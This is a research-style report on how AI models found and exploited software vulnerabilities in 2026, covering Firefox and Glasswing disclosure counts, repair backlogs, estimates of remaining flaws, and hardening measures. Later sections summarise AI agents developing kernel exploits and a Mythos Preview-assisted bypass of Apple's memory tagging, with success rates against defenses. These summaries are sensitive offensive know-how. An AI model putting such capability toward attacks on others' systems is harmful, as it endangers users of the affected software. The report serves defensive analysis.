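Of the 423 bugs, 271 were found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third of them with fuzzing and other older techniques. A Mozilla engineer told TechRadar that there were almost no false alarms by the end of the process.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing could trigger them and that they showed symptoms such as misused memory. It generally doesn't build exploits to check whether an attacker could use such a bug, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more. Firefox also runs each site's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

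One fix can still undo a lot of work by attackers. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working exploits, Mozilla patched a flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), five of the six teams that had registered a Firefox attack withdrew as a result.

Mozilla kept using AI to find and fix flaws after April and moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, had found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high. The two counts may overlap, because Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in its notice for Firefox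 159 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). Some of the 81 may also be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. Even so, after Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws with one model, dozens of serious ones remained that another model could find.

OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of the flaws entering the code. Searching each code change can catch a flaw before most users receive it. A Chrome update in late October fixed 52 flaws, four of them critical, but that count does not show how many of them an AI found.

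### Glasswing's growing queue

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot check the partners' total, because publishing unfixed flaws would put users at risk.

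In May, the people who maintain open-source projects had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Across all severities, the share was 6%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied its figures from Anthropic's public tally. By November, Anthropic (2026) put the share across all severities at 12%.

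| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Most suspected flaws never reach a maintainer. Six outside security firms reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 without this check, in some cases because maintainers asked for the raw findings. Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck.

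Repair is slower still. Between the two dates in the table, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of fixes by about three a day. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports outstanding in November, even if they received no new ones. The rates are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in the November update.

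In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were recent, and finders customarily allow 90 days for a repair. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The recency of the reports no longer explains much. By November, the 90 days had run out for everything reported by 22 May, but even if all 629 fixes made by then were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Anthropic also wrote that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws.

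Projects with paid staff patch flaws faster than those that rely on volunteers. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning one's own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster mainly because companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

Outsiders have questioned the totals from the start. Anthropic announced more than 500 flaws in February. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) noted that the company had named only three of them, none of which seemed to have a CVE number. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

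Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the description later. Anyone can then check that the description matches the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity audited this list for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. About five months into the project, the list marked 202 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's headline figure was 421. Another 245 entries were withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the high share of confirmed flaws (94.2%). The withdrawals are weak evidence for that doubt, because entries also count as withdrawn if they duplicated a known issue or if an edit gave them a new fingerprint (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*,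 2026). But under the same page's definition, confirmed flaws include duplicates and bugs that a maintainer has decided not to fix, so the 94.2% overstates how many reports lead to a useful repair.

Garrity's more damaging finding is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms' ratings fell between the two. By May, they had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and they confirmed the rating for 62.4%. A count of severe flaws based on Claude's ratings may therefore be nearly twice what maintainers would accept.

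Waiting in the queue also wastes work, because someone else may report or fix a flaw first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to an earlier look at the list by VulnCheck, the company AISLE reported a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

### What maintainers have to sort

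Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool built into many products. Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own* reports that he ended curl's cash rewards for reported flaws in January 2026, after seven AI-written reports in a week contained no real vulnerability. Mythos Preview later produced five reports on curl. According to Garrity, Stenberg judged one to be a vulnerability, one a harmless bug and three false alarms.

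Five reports are a small sample, but there is good reason to expect a worse result on curl than on most projects, because people have already searched its code hard. Suppose a scan raises three false alarms however many real flaws the program has. If it also finds 50 real flaws, 94% of its reports are correct, but if only one flaw is left to find, 25% are. A tool can therefore look very accurate when it first searches neglected code and much less accurate on code like curl's. If each report takes two hours to check, maintainers spend just over two hours per real flaw in the first case and eight in the second. Checking therefore takes more time per real flaw as the software improves, quite apart from the cost of searching.

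Mozilla had a similar problem with reports from outsiders. In the spring, because AI-assisted reports were increasing, it changed the rewards it pays for reported flaws to favor new and high-impact findings (Mozilla, 2026).

OpenAI's Daybreak program pays people to sort the findings before maintainers see them. Under its Patch the Planet initiative, engineers from Trail of Bits, a security company, work with open-source projects, including curl. They reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write fixes the way the project prefers. OpenAI says the models produce many false positives and that this manual review is indispensable. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the initiative had produced 263 tested patches from 858 issues in 41 projects, and maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches.

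Some repairs are slow even with money and expert help. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, and another company, Wiz, found it independently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, maintainers, researchers and security providers worked for two months to prepare the fixes and protections.

### Agents on kernels, firmware and drivers

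Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University describe the steps from suspecting a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to fixing it. The kernel has over 30 million lines of code, and each change goes through the maintainer of that part, a review on a mailing list and a trial in a combined version of the kernel. Although Google has fuzzed the kernel continuously since 2016, Bajaj's team found about 200 distinct crashes using publicly available models.

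One bug was in the feature that lets several network cards act as one. To broadcast a packet, the kernel sends a copy through each card except the last, which gets the original. Before each send, the code checked whether the card was the last on the list. If someone added a card during a broadcast, the kernel could send the original through the old last card, free the packet's memory, and then try to send it again through the new card. The fix was a single line that counts the cards once, before the first send.

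The flaw had been in the code for over four years. A fuzzer that looks for new code has no measure of progress toward such a flaw, which depends only on the timing of two pieces of code the fuzzer has already reached. An agent recognized which functions worked on the same list and had the fuzzer concentrate on them. After the fuzzer triggered a crash, working out the cause and writing a demonstration took several hours and no manual effort.

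Exploiting the flaw was harder because one of the kernel's safety checks stopped the program at once, and the agent failed for two days to get around it. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking feature could delay the second release of the memory. With that hint and some further advice, the agent finished the exploit, which earned $10,000 from a Google reward program. Newer models may need less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same setup.

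On XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, the team ran a separate search for each combination of component and type of flaw. One flaw it found was a reversed comparison that made the code reuse a block of memory when the block was too small instead of when it was large enough. Any program on the machine could trigger the flaw, and Apple shipped it from September 2023 until March 2026. For firmware and Windows drivers, the agents worked from decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from the finished program. In one search of a driver without published source code, the decompiler was not running, but the agent still found problems with a much cruder tool. So searching without source code does not require a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

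### The price of a confirmed flaw

Few campaigns publish what they spent. The figures that exist cover very different things.

| Search | Published sum | Cost per flaw | Failed runs included | Human checking included | Repair included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Just under $20,000 | About $330 to $560 per finding, taking "several dozen" as 36 to 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Human audits arranged by OSTIF | $2.8 million | About $12,000 per finding | Yes | Yes | In part |
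| OpenAI's support for open-source security | $17 million committed | About $20,000 per issue or $119,000 per accepted fix, if spent in full | Unclear | In part | In part |

Only the OpenBSD figure gives the cost of an AI search by itself, and it covers just the computing. OpenAI's $17 million is a pledge that also covers credits for maintainers and help beyond the 41 projects, so the cost per fix should drop as the work goes on. The table excludes the cost of rediscovering known flaws, such as Xint's $4.24 for one in V8.

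Suppose a finding costs $450 in computing, and an engineer who costs $1,000 a day takes two days to check and fix it. Labor is then over 80% of the $2,450 total, so a 90% drop in the price of computing would cut the defender's bill by only 17%. Attackers would benefit more from the lower price because they don't pay for repairs, although they do have to develop an exploit.

This changes what the defender's budget means in the mathematical models, which assume that someone fixes every flaw the defender finds. Suppose an attacker finds ten flaws, eight of which the defender had already found. If the defender has fixed all eight, the attacker can still use two. If it has fixed only one of the eight, roughly the share fixed among Glasswing's open-source reports, the attacker can use nine. Such a defender needs people to make repairs, or AI systems that can make them reliably.

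It is uncertain how well AI can take over the repairs. Lbath and colleagues found less evidence on repair than on any other task they examined. A fix must remove the cause without breaking anything else, and they cite an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports the largest figure, more than 500,000 findings that OpenAI's scanning tool has automatically determined are fixed. This is weak evidence because nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how many of those findings were real flaws.

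### Totals without budgets

The teams running these campaigns rarely publish how much searching they did, so their totals do not show how the number of flaws found grows with the amount of searching. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Between the two releases, Mozilla had also built its own search system and spread the search over many machines. Without the token counts, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from a larger search.

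Glasswing's totals grew partly because Anthropic moved on to new projects. From May to November, the number of projects with reports rose 2.4-fold, while reports per project rose only from 5.7 to 7.5. The first flaws in a newly searched program tend to be the easiest to find. A searcher can therefore keep finding flaws at a steady rate by adding programs, even if each further flaw in the old ones costs far more than the last, but a defender responsible for only one program cannot.

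The companies that sell the models also decide which searches to publicize, and they have little reason to announce one that found nothing. Public records offer a partial check, and they support the claim that vulnerability discovery has changed. Lbath and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 CVE records and found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, with a growing share rated high or critical. Severe flaws that had been in widely used code for a decade or more were found several times as often as before.

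The size of the increase is less certain, because the counting rules vary. Software makers don't have to request a CVE number for a flaw they find themselves. Mozilla used to group such flaws, so three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150. It now issues a separate notice for each flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

The same study found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix, based on about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. This is compatible with Glasswing's growing queue, because repair times exist only for flaws that have been fixed and can look normal while unfixed ones accumulate.

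## Does the supply of flaws run down?

Fixing a flaw hurts an attacker only if the attacker has found it or would have found it later. Suppose an attacker secretly knows of ten flaws in a program, and the defender finds and fixes fifteen at random. If the program contains twenty flaws, the attacker loses seven or eight on average. If it contains ten thousand, the attacker will almost certainly keep all ten. When flaws are plentiful, each fix therefore achieves almost nothing against an attacker unless both sides tend to find the same ones.

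Security experts have long disagreed about how plentiful flaws are. In 2014 Dan Geer suggested that the US government might buy every zero-day at ten times the market price (Threatpost, *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*). That would work only if flaws were scarce enough for one buyer to exhaust the supply. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful, which would make it rare for two searchers to find the same one. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, describe both positions and try to test them with data. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so the evidence has to come from overlap, the share of flaws found by one searcher that another also finds.

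### A fuzzer and an AI agent on the same code

Groß (2026) compared two systems that Google uses to search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, for bugs in *Fuzzers vs. AI*. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and usually starts testing new code within a few hours. BigSleep is an AI agent that reviews new code once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Groß works for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, and took the bug counts from Chrome's public bug tracker.

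| April to September 2026 | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without marked duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a find. Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, so Fuzzilli leads in the second row. But Fuzzilli often reported the same bug more than once. If two crashes look slightly different, Google's software may file them separately, then close the second report when the fix for the first crash also stops the second. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities for which a developer had written a fix, and regards the result of 45 to 37 as roughly a tie.

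The overlap in the tracker was 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug soon after the first report, before the other system can find it. Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the two systems could in principle overlap by about 60%. Tests on known bugs can overestimate the overlap if a language model's training data included descriptions of the bugs.

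Even at 60% overlap, a defender who used only one of the methods would miss about four in ten of the flaws found by an attacker who used the other. Groß recommends that software makers use both. The study does not compare the two systems' costs. Google's engineers had worked on making the fuzzing system efficient, but not BigSleep, and had tuned neither for the lowest cost per bug. The overlap therefore can't be translated into a spending ratio. Both systems also belong to Google, which is a defender, and a real attacker can deliberately look where the defender does not.

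### What happened to a secret stockpile

The RAND Corporation obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group of vulnerability researchers it calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Their overlap figures of under 1% after 90 days and 40% after fourteen years come from these records. If the group had cleared out its stockpile once a year, outsiders would typically have discovered 5.76% of it each time.

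Exploits survived for an average of 6.9 years before someone else found and disclosed the flaws they used. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. None of the factors examined here (the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was available) clearly predicted how long an exploit lasted, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

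The survival data suggest more overlap than the 5.76% figure does. Ablon and Bogart obtained the 6.9 years by assuming a constant risk of discovery, which implies that outsiders find about 13% of the surviving flaws each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). The 5.76% is a median of widely varying yearly results, so it gives little weight to years in which the group lost many exploits. The survival estimate also covers only 127 of the 207 exploits.

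Flashpoint, a company that maintains a vulnerability database, objected that nobody outside RAND could check the data. The source had also removed 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive. If those were still secret and in use, the true overlap would be lower. More flaws become public as time passes, which weakens Flashpoint's objection that the result ranged suspiciously from under 1% to 40% depending on the period. A better objection is that software changes a great deal in fourteen years, and many of the products may have become obsolete.

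### How often two people report the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records and a much larger sample. Of the 2,679 vulnerabilities they collected, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had at least two independent finders. The share was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first.

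Their first version, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and gave a higher yearly rediscovery rate, 15% to 20%. Herr and colleagues also estimated that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year. The revised version leaves out duplicates in Chrome's records that were repeat reports by Google's own fuzzing system or by the same person. It also drops the estimate about government secrets, because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws it holds.

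The corrected rates could still be too low. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the patch. Projects also fail to record some repeat finds. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. A few errors raise the rates instead, as when someone reports a flaw under several names to collect more than one reward.

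The largest gap between the two studies is in the first three months, when Herr and colleagues found an overlap of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, against RAND's 0.87%. They measured whether any two people who report flaws find the same one, while RAND measured whether the public finds flaws that a skilled group has selected for use in attacks. RAND's measure is more relevant to defending against a well-funded attacker, but its sample is small and secret. A leaked set of tools from the US National Security Agency also gives one direct look at a government's stockpile. Of five serious vulnerabilities in the tools, one had already been found by others and patched. Herr and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into a 20% rate from five cases.

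In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and patching flaws does much good in the long run. Andy Ozment replied in 2005 with the earliest measurement of how often people independently find the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Just under 8% of the vulnerabilities had more than one credited finder, according to Herr and colleagues. Ozment noted that some of those finders may have worked together, which would make the rate too high, and that there was little time to record a second find, which would make it too low.

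Ozment and Stuart Schechter later studied the density of flaws in OpenBSD. Ablon and Bogart cite their result as between zero and 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of code. This density is low, but it covers only flaws reported by 2006. It does not include the flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, which had been there since 1998.

A simulation of the zero-day market by Katie Moussouris and colleagues from MIT, Harvard and Facebook gave a 9% overlap between attackers and defenders in young software and 0.8% in mature software (Ablon and Bogart quote the second figure as 0.08%). A lower overlap in mature software makes sense because searchers tend to meet at the easy flaws, and fewer of those are left. But the figures come from a model, and by late 2017 the team had published no paper explaining its method. V8 is also mature, yet BigSleep and Fuzzilli overlapped by at least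 25%. Moussouris's practical conclusion fits this result. She concluded that better search tools do more than rewards for individual bugs to help defenders find the flaws attackers hold. According to Threatpost, she expected this to matter most in mature software.

### From overlap to the number of flaws left

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, works for flaws. If one searcher finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is:

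N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two searchers each find 40 flaws, with 16 of them found by both. The second searcher has then found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it has also found 40% of all flaws, its 40 are 40% of the total, so there are 100. Together the two have found 64, so 36 would remain.

This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the searchers work independently. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. In each case the program has 100 flaws and each searcher finds 40.

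| The program's 100 flaws | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated left | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 16 | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| 50 easy (75% chance each), 50 hard (5% each) | 28 | 57 | 5 | 48 |
| Each searcher has a 75% chance with a different 50, and 5% with the rest | 4 | 427 | 350 | 24 |

When some flaws are much harder to find than others, as is normal in fuzzing, both searchers find mostly the easy ones. Their finds overlap so much that the program looks almost clean while nearly half of its flaws remain, so an estimate of the remaining flaws from two similar searchers is better treated as a minimum. If the searchers use very different methods, the estimate is too high, because they share few finds even when few flaws remain.

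In the V8 study, the estimate of undiscovered flaws depends heavily on how much the two systems' findings overlapped. If the 25% is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities that the two systems found in six months, about 16 were common to both, and the formula gives about 36 that neither found. If the 60% applied to the same counts, about 31 would be common to both, and the formula would give only three that neither found. Both estimates assume a fixed set of flaws, but V8's developers were adding and fixing code throughout the six months.

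### The case for depletion

The hopeful argument is that defenders can use AI to find and fix many of the flaws that attackers hold. Before AI, every search method took scarce human time, so large parts of important programs got little attention. Attackers and defenders each examined a small sample of the code and rarely found the same flaws. An AI agent can read a whole program cheaply. If both sides cover nearly all the code, they will find many of the same flaws, and fixes will start to empty the attackers' stockpiles. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal growth in effort helps the defender after this point.

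Tony Anscombe, who writes for the security company ESET, expects a peak in discoveries for similar reasons. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, he argues that AI could work through a thirty-year backlog of software. After that, only better models would find new flaws in it, and developers would use the same models to check new code before release. He admits that this may be too optimistic.

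The argument depends on how much the first thorough search finds. If a model finds 75% of the serious flaws in a program and the developers fix them all, all later models combined can find at most a third as many in the same code. If it finds 20%, most of the flaws remain. Many serious flaws are easy to recognize once someone reads the right lines, which makes the higher figure more likely. Others, like the flaw in Linux's network broadcasts, depend on timing or on how distant parts of a program interact, and a model can read every line without noticing them.

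### Where further flaws come from

Developers keep adding code. BigSleep's 45 vulnerabilities came from a system assigned to review new V8 code, which suggests that developers were adding more than seven serious flaws a month to this heavily tested program. The daily search also removed them early. An attacker's opportunities depend on how many flaws are present at any one time, which is the rate at which developers add them multiplied by how long they last on average. If developers add ten a month and each lasts two months on average, about twenty are present.

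AI-written code could change both numbers. If AI tools doubled the amount of new code and left the number of flaws per line unchanged, defenders would have to find and fix flaws twice as fast to keep the total at twenty. If the tools produced code with fewer flaws, or checked it before release, the total could fall instead. Either way, the cost of keeping up depends on how fast a project adds flaws, regardless of what attackers spend. A steady supply of new flaws therefore means defenders must keep spending, but it does not by itself create a spending race.

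New search methods can find more flaws in old code. Google (2024) describes a flaw about two decades old that the company's existing fuzzing setups could not have reached. It was found when an AI model wrote new ones. In the library cJSON, an AI-written setup found a vulnerability in a function that a human-written one was already testing. Similarly, Google's researchers could not use fuzzing to rediscover BigSleep's first publicized find, a flaw in the database program SQLite, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

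AI also seems to find a different mix of flaws. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing both the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that the flaws AI discovered were more likely to let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely. A defender who has exhausted one method may therefore still have many dangerous flaws that another method can find.

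### Can anyone put a limit on what remains?

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues from the theory of computing that there are always more flaws to find. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Whether an attacker can make a program reveal a password is such a question, so no method can find all the flaws in all programs. Spring concludes that flaws are, for practical purposes, unlimited, and that defenders should put money into fast patching and systems that can withstand a break-in.

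Real computers are finite, but Spring replies that a networked program can receive endless input, and that even a modest isolated program has far too many possible states to check. The argument also relies on a broad definition of a vulnerability, as anything that lets someone violate a security policy. A server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is working correctly if its owner meant it to be public, but has a vulnerability if its owner meant it only for one office. A change of use can therefore create a vulnerability even if the code stays the same.

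This is a good argument against ever declaring software in general free of flaws, but a weaker one about any particular program. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but someone can still prove that one program lacks one kind of flaw, and Spring acknowledges that specialized tools do this well. A program can also accept endless inputs without containing endless mistakes, since a million inputs may trigger the same missing check, which one line of code can fix.

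A system can be safe even if some flaws remain, because an attacker with a limited budget can afford to find only the cheaper ones. However, as AI prices fall, the same budget is enough to find more of them.

### Code that several models have searched

To test cleanly whether the supply of flaws runs down, researchers would fix everything one model finds in a program, leave the program otherwise unchanged, and give the next model the same budget to search it. The public data from 2026 only approximate this test. Yan Shoshitaishvili's team at Arizona State University came close to searching one program repeatedly in its work on the Linux kernel, which he described in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

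| Search of the Linux kernel | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPT models | About 300 |
| Anthropic's Mythos, as reported in the press | 479 |
| Three GPT models with workflows similar to those used with Mythos | About 600 |
| The same, after training on the properties of known flaws | About 1,000 |

According to WeLiveSecurity, the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up and propose fixes. Most were therefore probably still in the kernel during the next search, and the last count may include many flaws found earlier. It is unclear from the counts whether fixes were using up the supply. But the first search was far from complete, since better methods found more than three times as many flaws. Much of the increase came from improvements in how the team used its models.

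The number of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly security updates also had not fallen by the summer. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. These totals cover many products, and only 208 of the June flaws were directly Microsoft's, so they are weak evidence about any one program.

Firefox offers a better test because Mozilla fixed the flaws that the first model, Mythos Preview, found. Mythos Preview found 180 (69%) of the 261 high-severity flaws that it and GPT-6 Cyber found in total. Excluding any flaws that developers added after April would raise that share, while counting the unknown number of flaws that both models missed would lower it.

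## Hardened software: evidence that design raises the attacker's cost

Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws one at a time, and another AI model still found dozens more. Hardening can deal with many flaws at once, which in the logarithmic model lets a defender spend far less for the same safety. Judging by Google's figures for Android, changing the programming language can remove far more than 90% of one large class of flaws.

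### Memory-safe languages

A program written in C or C++ has to keep track of where its data is in memory and when it has finished with each block. If it writes past the end of a block, or keeps using one it has released, it can overwrite unrelated data. An attacker who controls what gets written may then be able to take over the program. The FFmpeg flaw was a mistake of this kind.

Rust, a newer language for the same kinds of work, prevents most such mistakes. Its compiler rejects programs that might use a block of memory after releasing it. It also adds checks to array accesses, so a program that tries to access data past the end of an array stops instead of corrupting other data. Programmers can turn off some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

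Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in Rust. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up more than 70% of all Android vulnerabilities until 2021 and less than 20% in 2025. By then, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

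About 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe sections. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they alone should have contained about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if they had found only 1% of the Rust flaws, Rust's density would be 20 flaws per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++. The data also predate the large AI searches of 2026.

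The one Rust flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. It would have been hard to exploit anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, and a write past the end of a block crashed the program.

### Memory tagging

Much existing code will stay in C and C++ for years, and memory tagging can protect it without a rewrite. The system gives each block of memory a small number, called a tag, and stores the same tag in the pointer the program uses to reach the block. The processor compares the two tags at every access and halts the program if they differ. When the program releases a block, the system changes its tag, so old pointers to the block no longer match.

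Apple's version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, combines tagging with hardened memory allocators. It needs an A19 or M5 processor or later, according to Apple's security guide. Calif, the company that found the PHP flaw, says Apple spent five years and "probably billions of dollars" on the defense. Calif also cites Apple's finding that it disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, the iPhone's operating system, though those exploits predate the defense.

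In May 2026 Calif demonstrated the first public attack designed to get around Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement. Calif's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) describes how the attack starts from an ordinary user account on a Mac and ends with full control of the machine. It changes data that the core of the operating system trusts, without injecting any code. Mythos Preview helped find the two flaws and develop the exploit. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) puts the effort at three people and five days. One related fix from Apple corrected an arithmetic mistake in the code that is allowed to write to the system's protected memory.

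Comparing five days with five years makes the defense look weaker than it is. The attackers were specialists who already had an account on the machine. A stranger on the internet would have needed another exploit first. The two flaws also stopped being useful once Apple fixed them. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) report in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that the fixes are in macOS 26.6. Their company had by then reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

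### Sandboxes and removed features

A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from a flaw. Chrome uses two, one inside the other. The inner sandbox, in the V8 JavaScript engine, isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. These objects refer to anything outside that memory by an entry number in a table instead of an address, so a corrupted object cannot point to an arbitrary place outside it. The outer sandbox runs the whole page with few privileges. An attacker who wants to take over the computer has to get through both.

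Removing a feature also removes its flaws, including those that nobody has found. Anthropic had Claude look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493 issues. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of the issues were protections that had silently stopped working, and that others led to fixes in OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote machines. The count suggests that a lot remains to be removed, but it doesn't measure how much harder attacks become.

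Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional phone setting for people who expect sophisticated attacks, reduces the number of features an attacker can exploit. It blocks most types of message attachment and switches off some complex web technologies, which makes the phone less convenient to use.

### AI exploit writers against these defenses

The best measurements of how much such defenses hinder attackers come from tests in which AI agents write exploits with the defenses off and then on. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit that ran unauthorized code.

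The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses on. These included V8's inner sandbox; address randomization, which loads code and data at unpredictable places in memory; and the stack canary, a secret value used to detect when an overflow has overwritten the data a function needs to return safely.

| Model | Exploits, defenses off | Exploits, defenses on | Computing per exploit, off | Computing per exploit, on |
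|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | about $260 | about $1,480 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | about $420 | about $7,600 |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 | – | – |

Each cost is the price of attempting all 898 tasks divided by the number of exploits, assuming that an attempt costs the same with the defenses on. On that basis, the defenses made an exploit 18 times as expensive for GPT-5.4, almost six times for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 times for Mythos Preview. The figure for GPT-5.4 is based on only three exploits, but the weaker models produced none. Defenses that make flaws harder to exploit therefore seem to lose much of their value as models improve.

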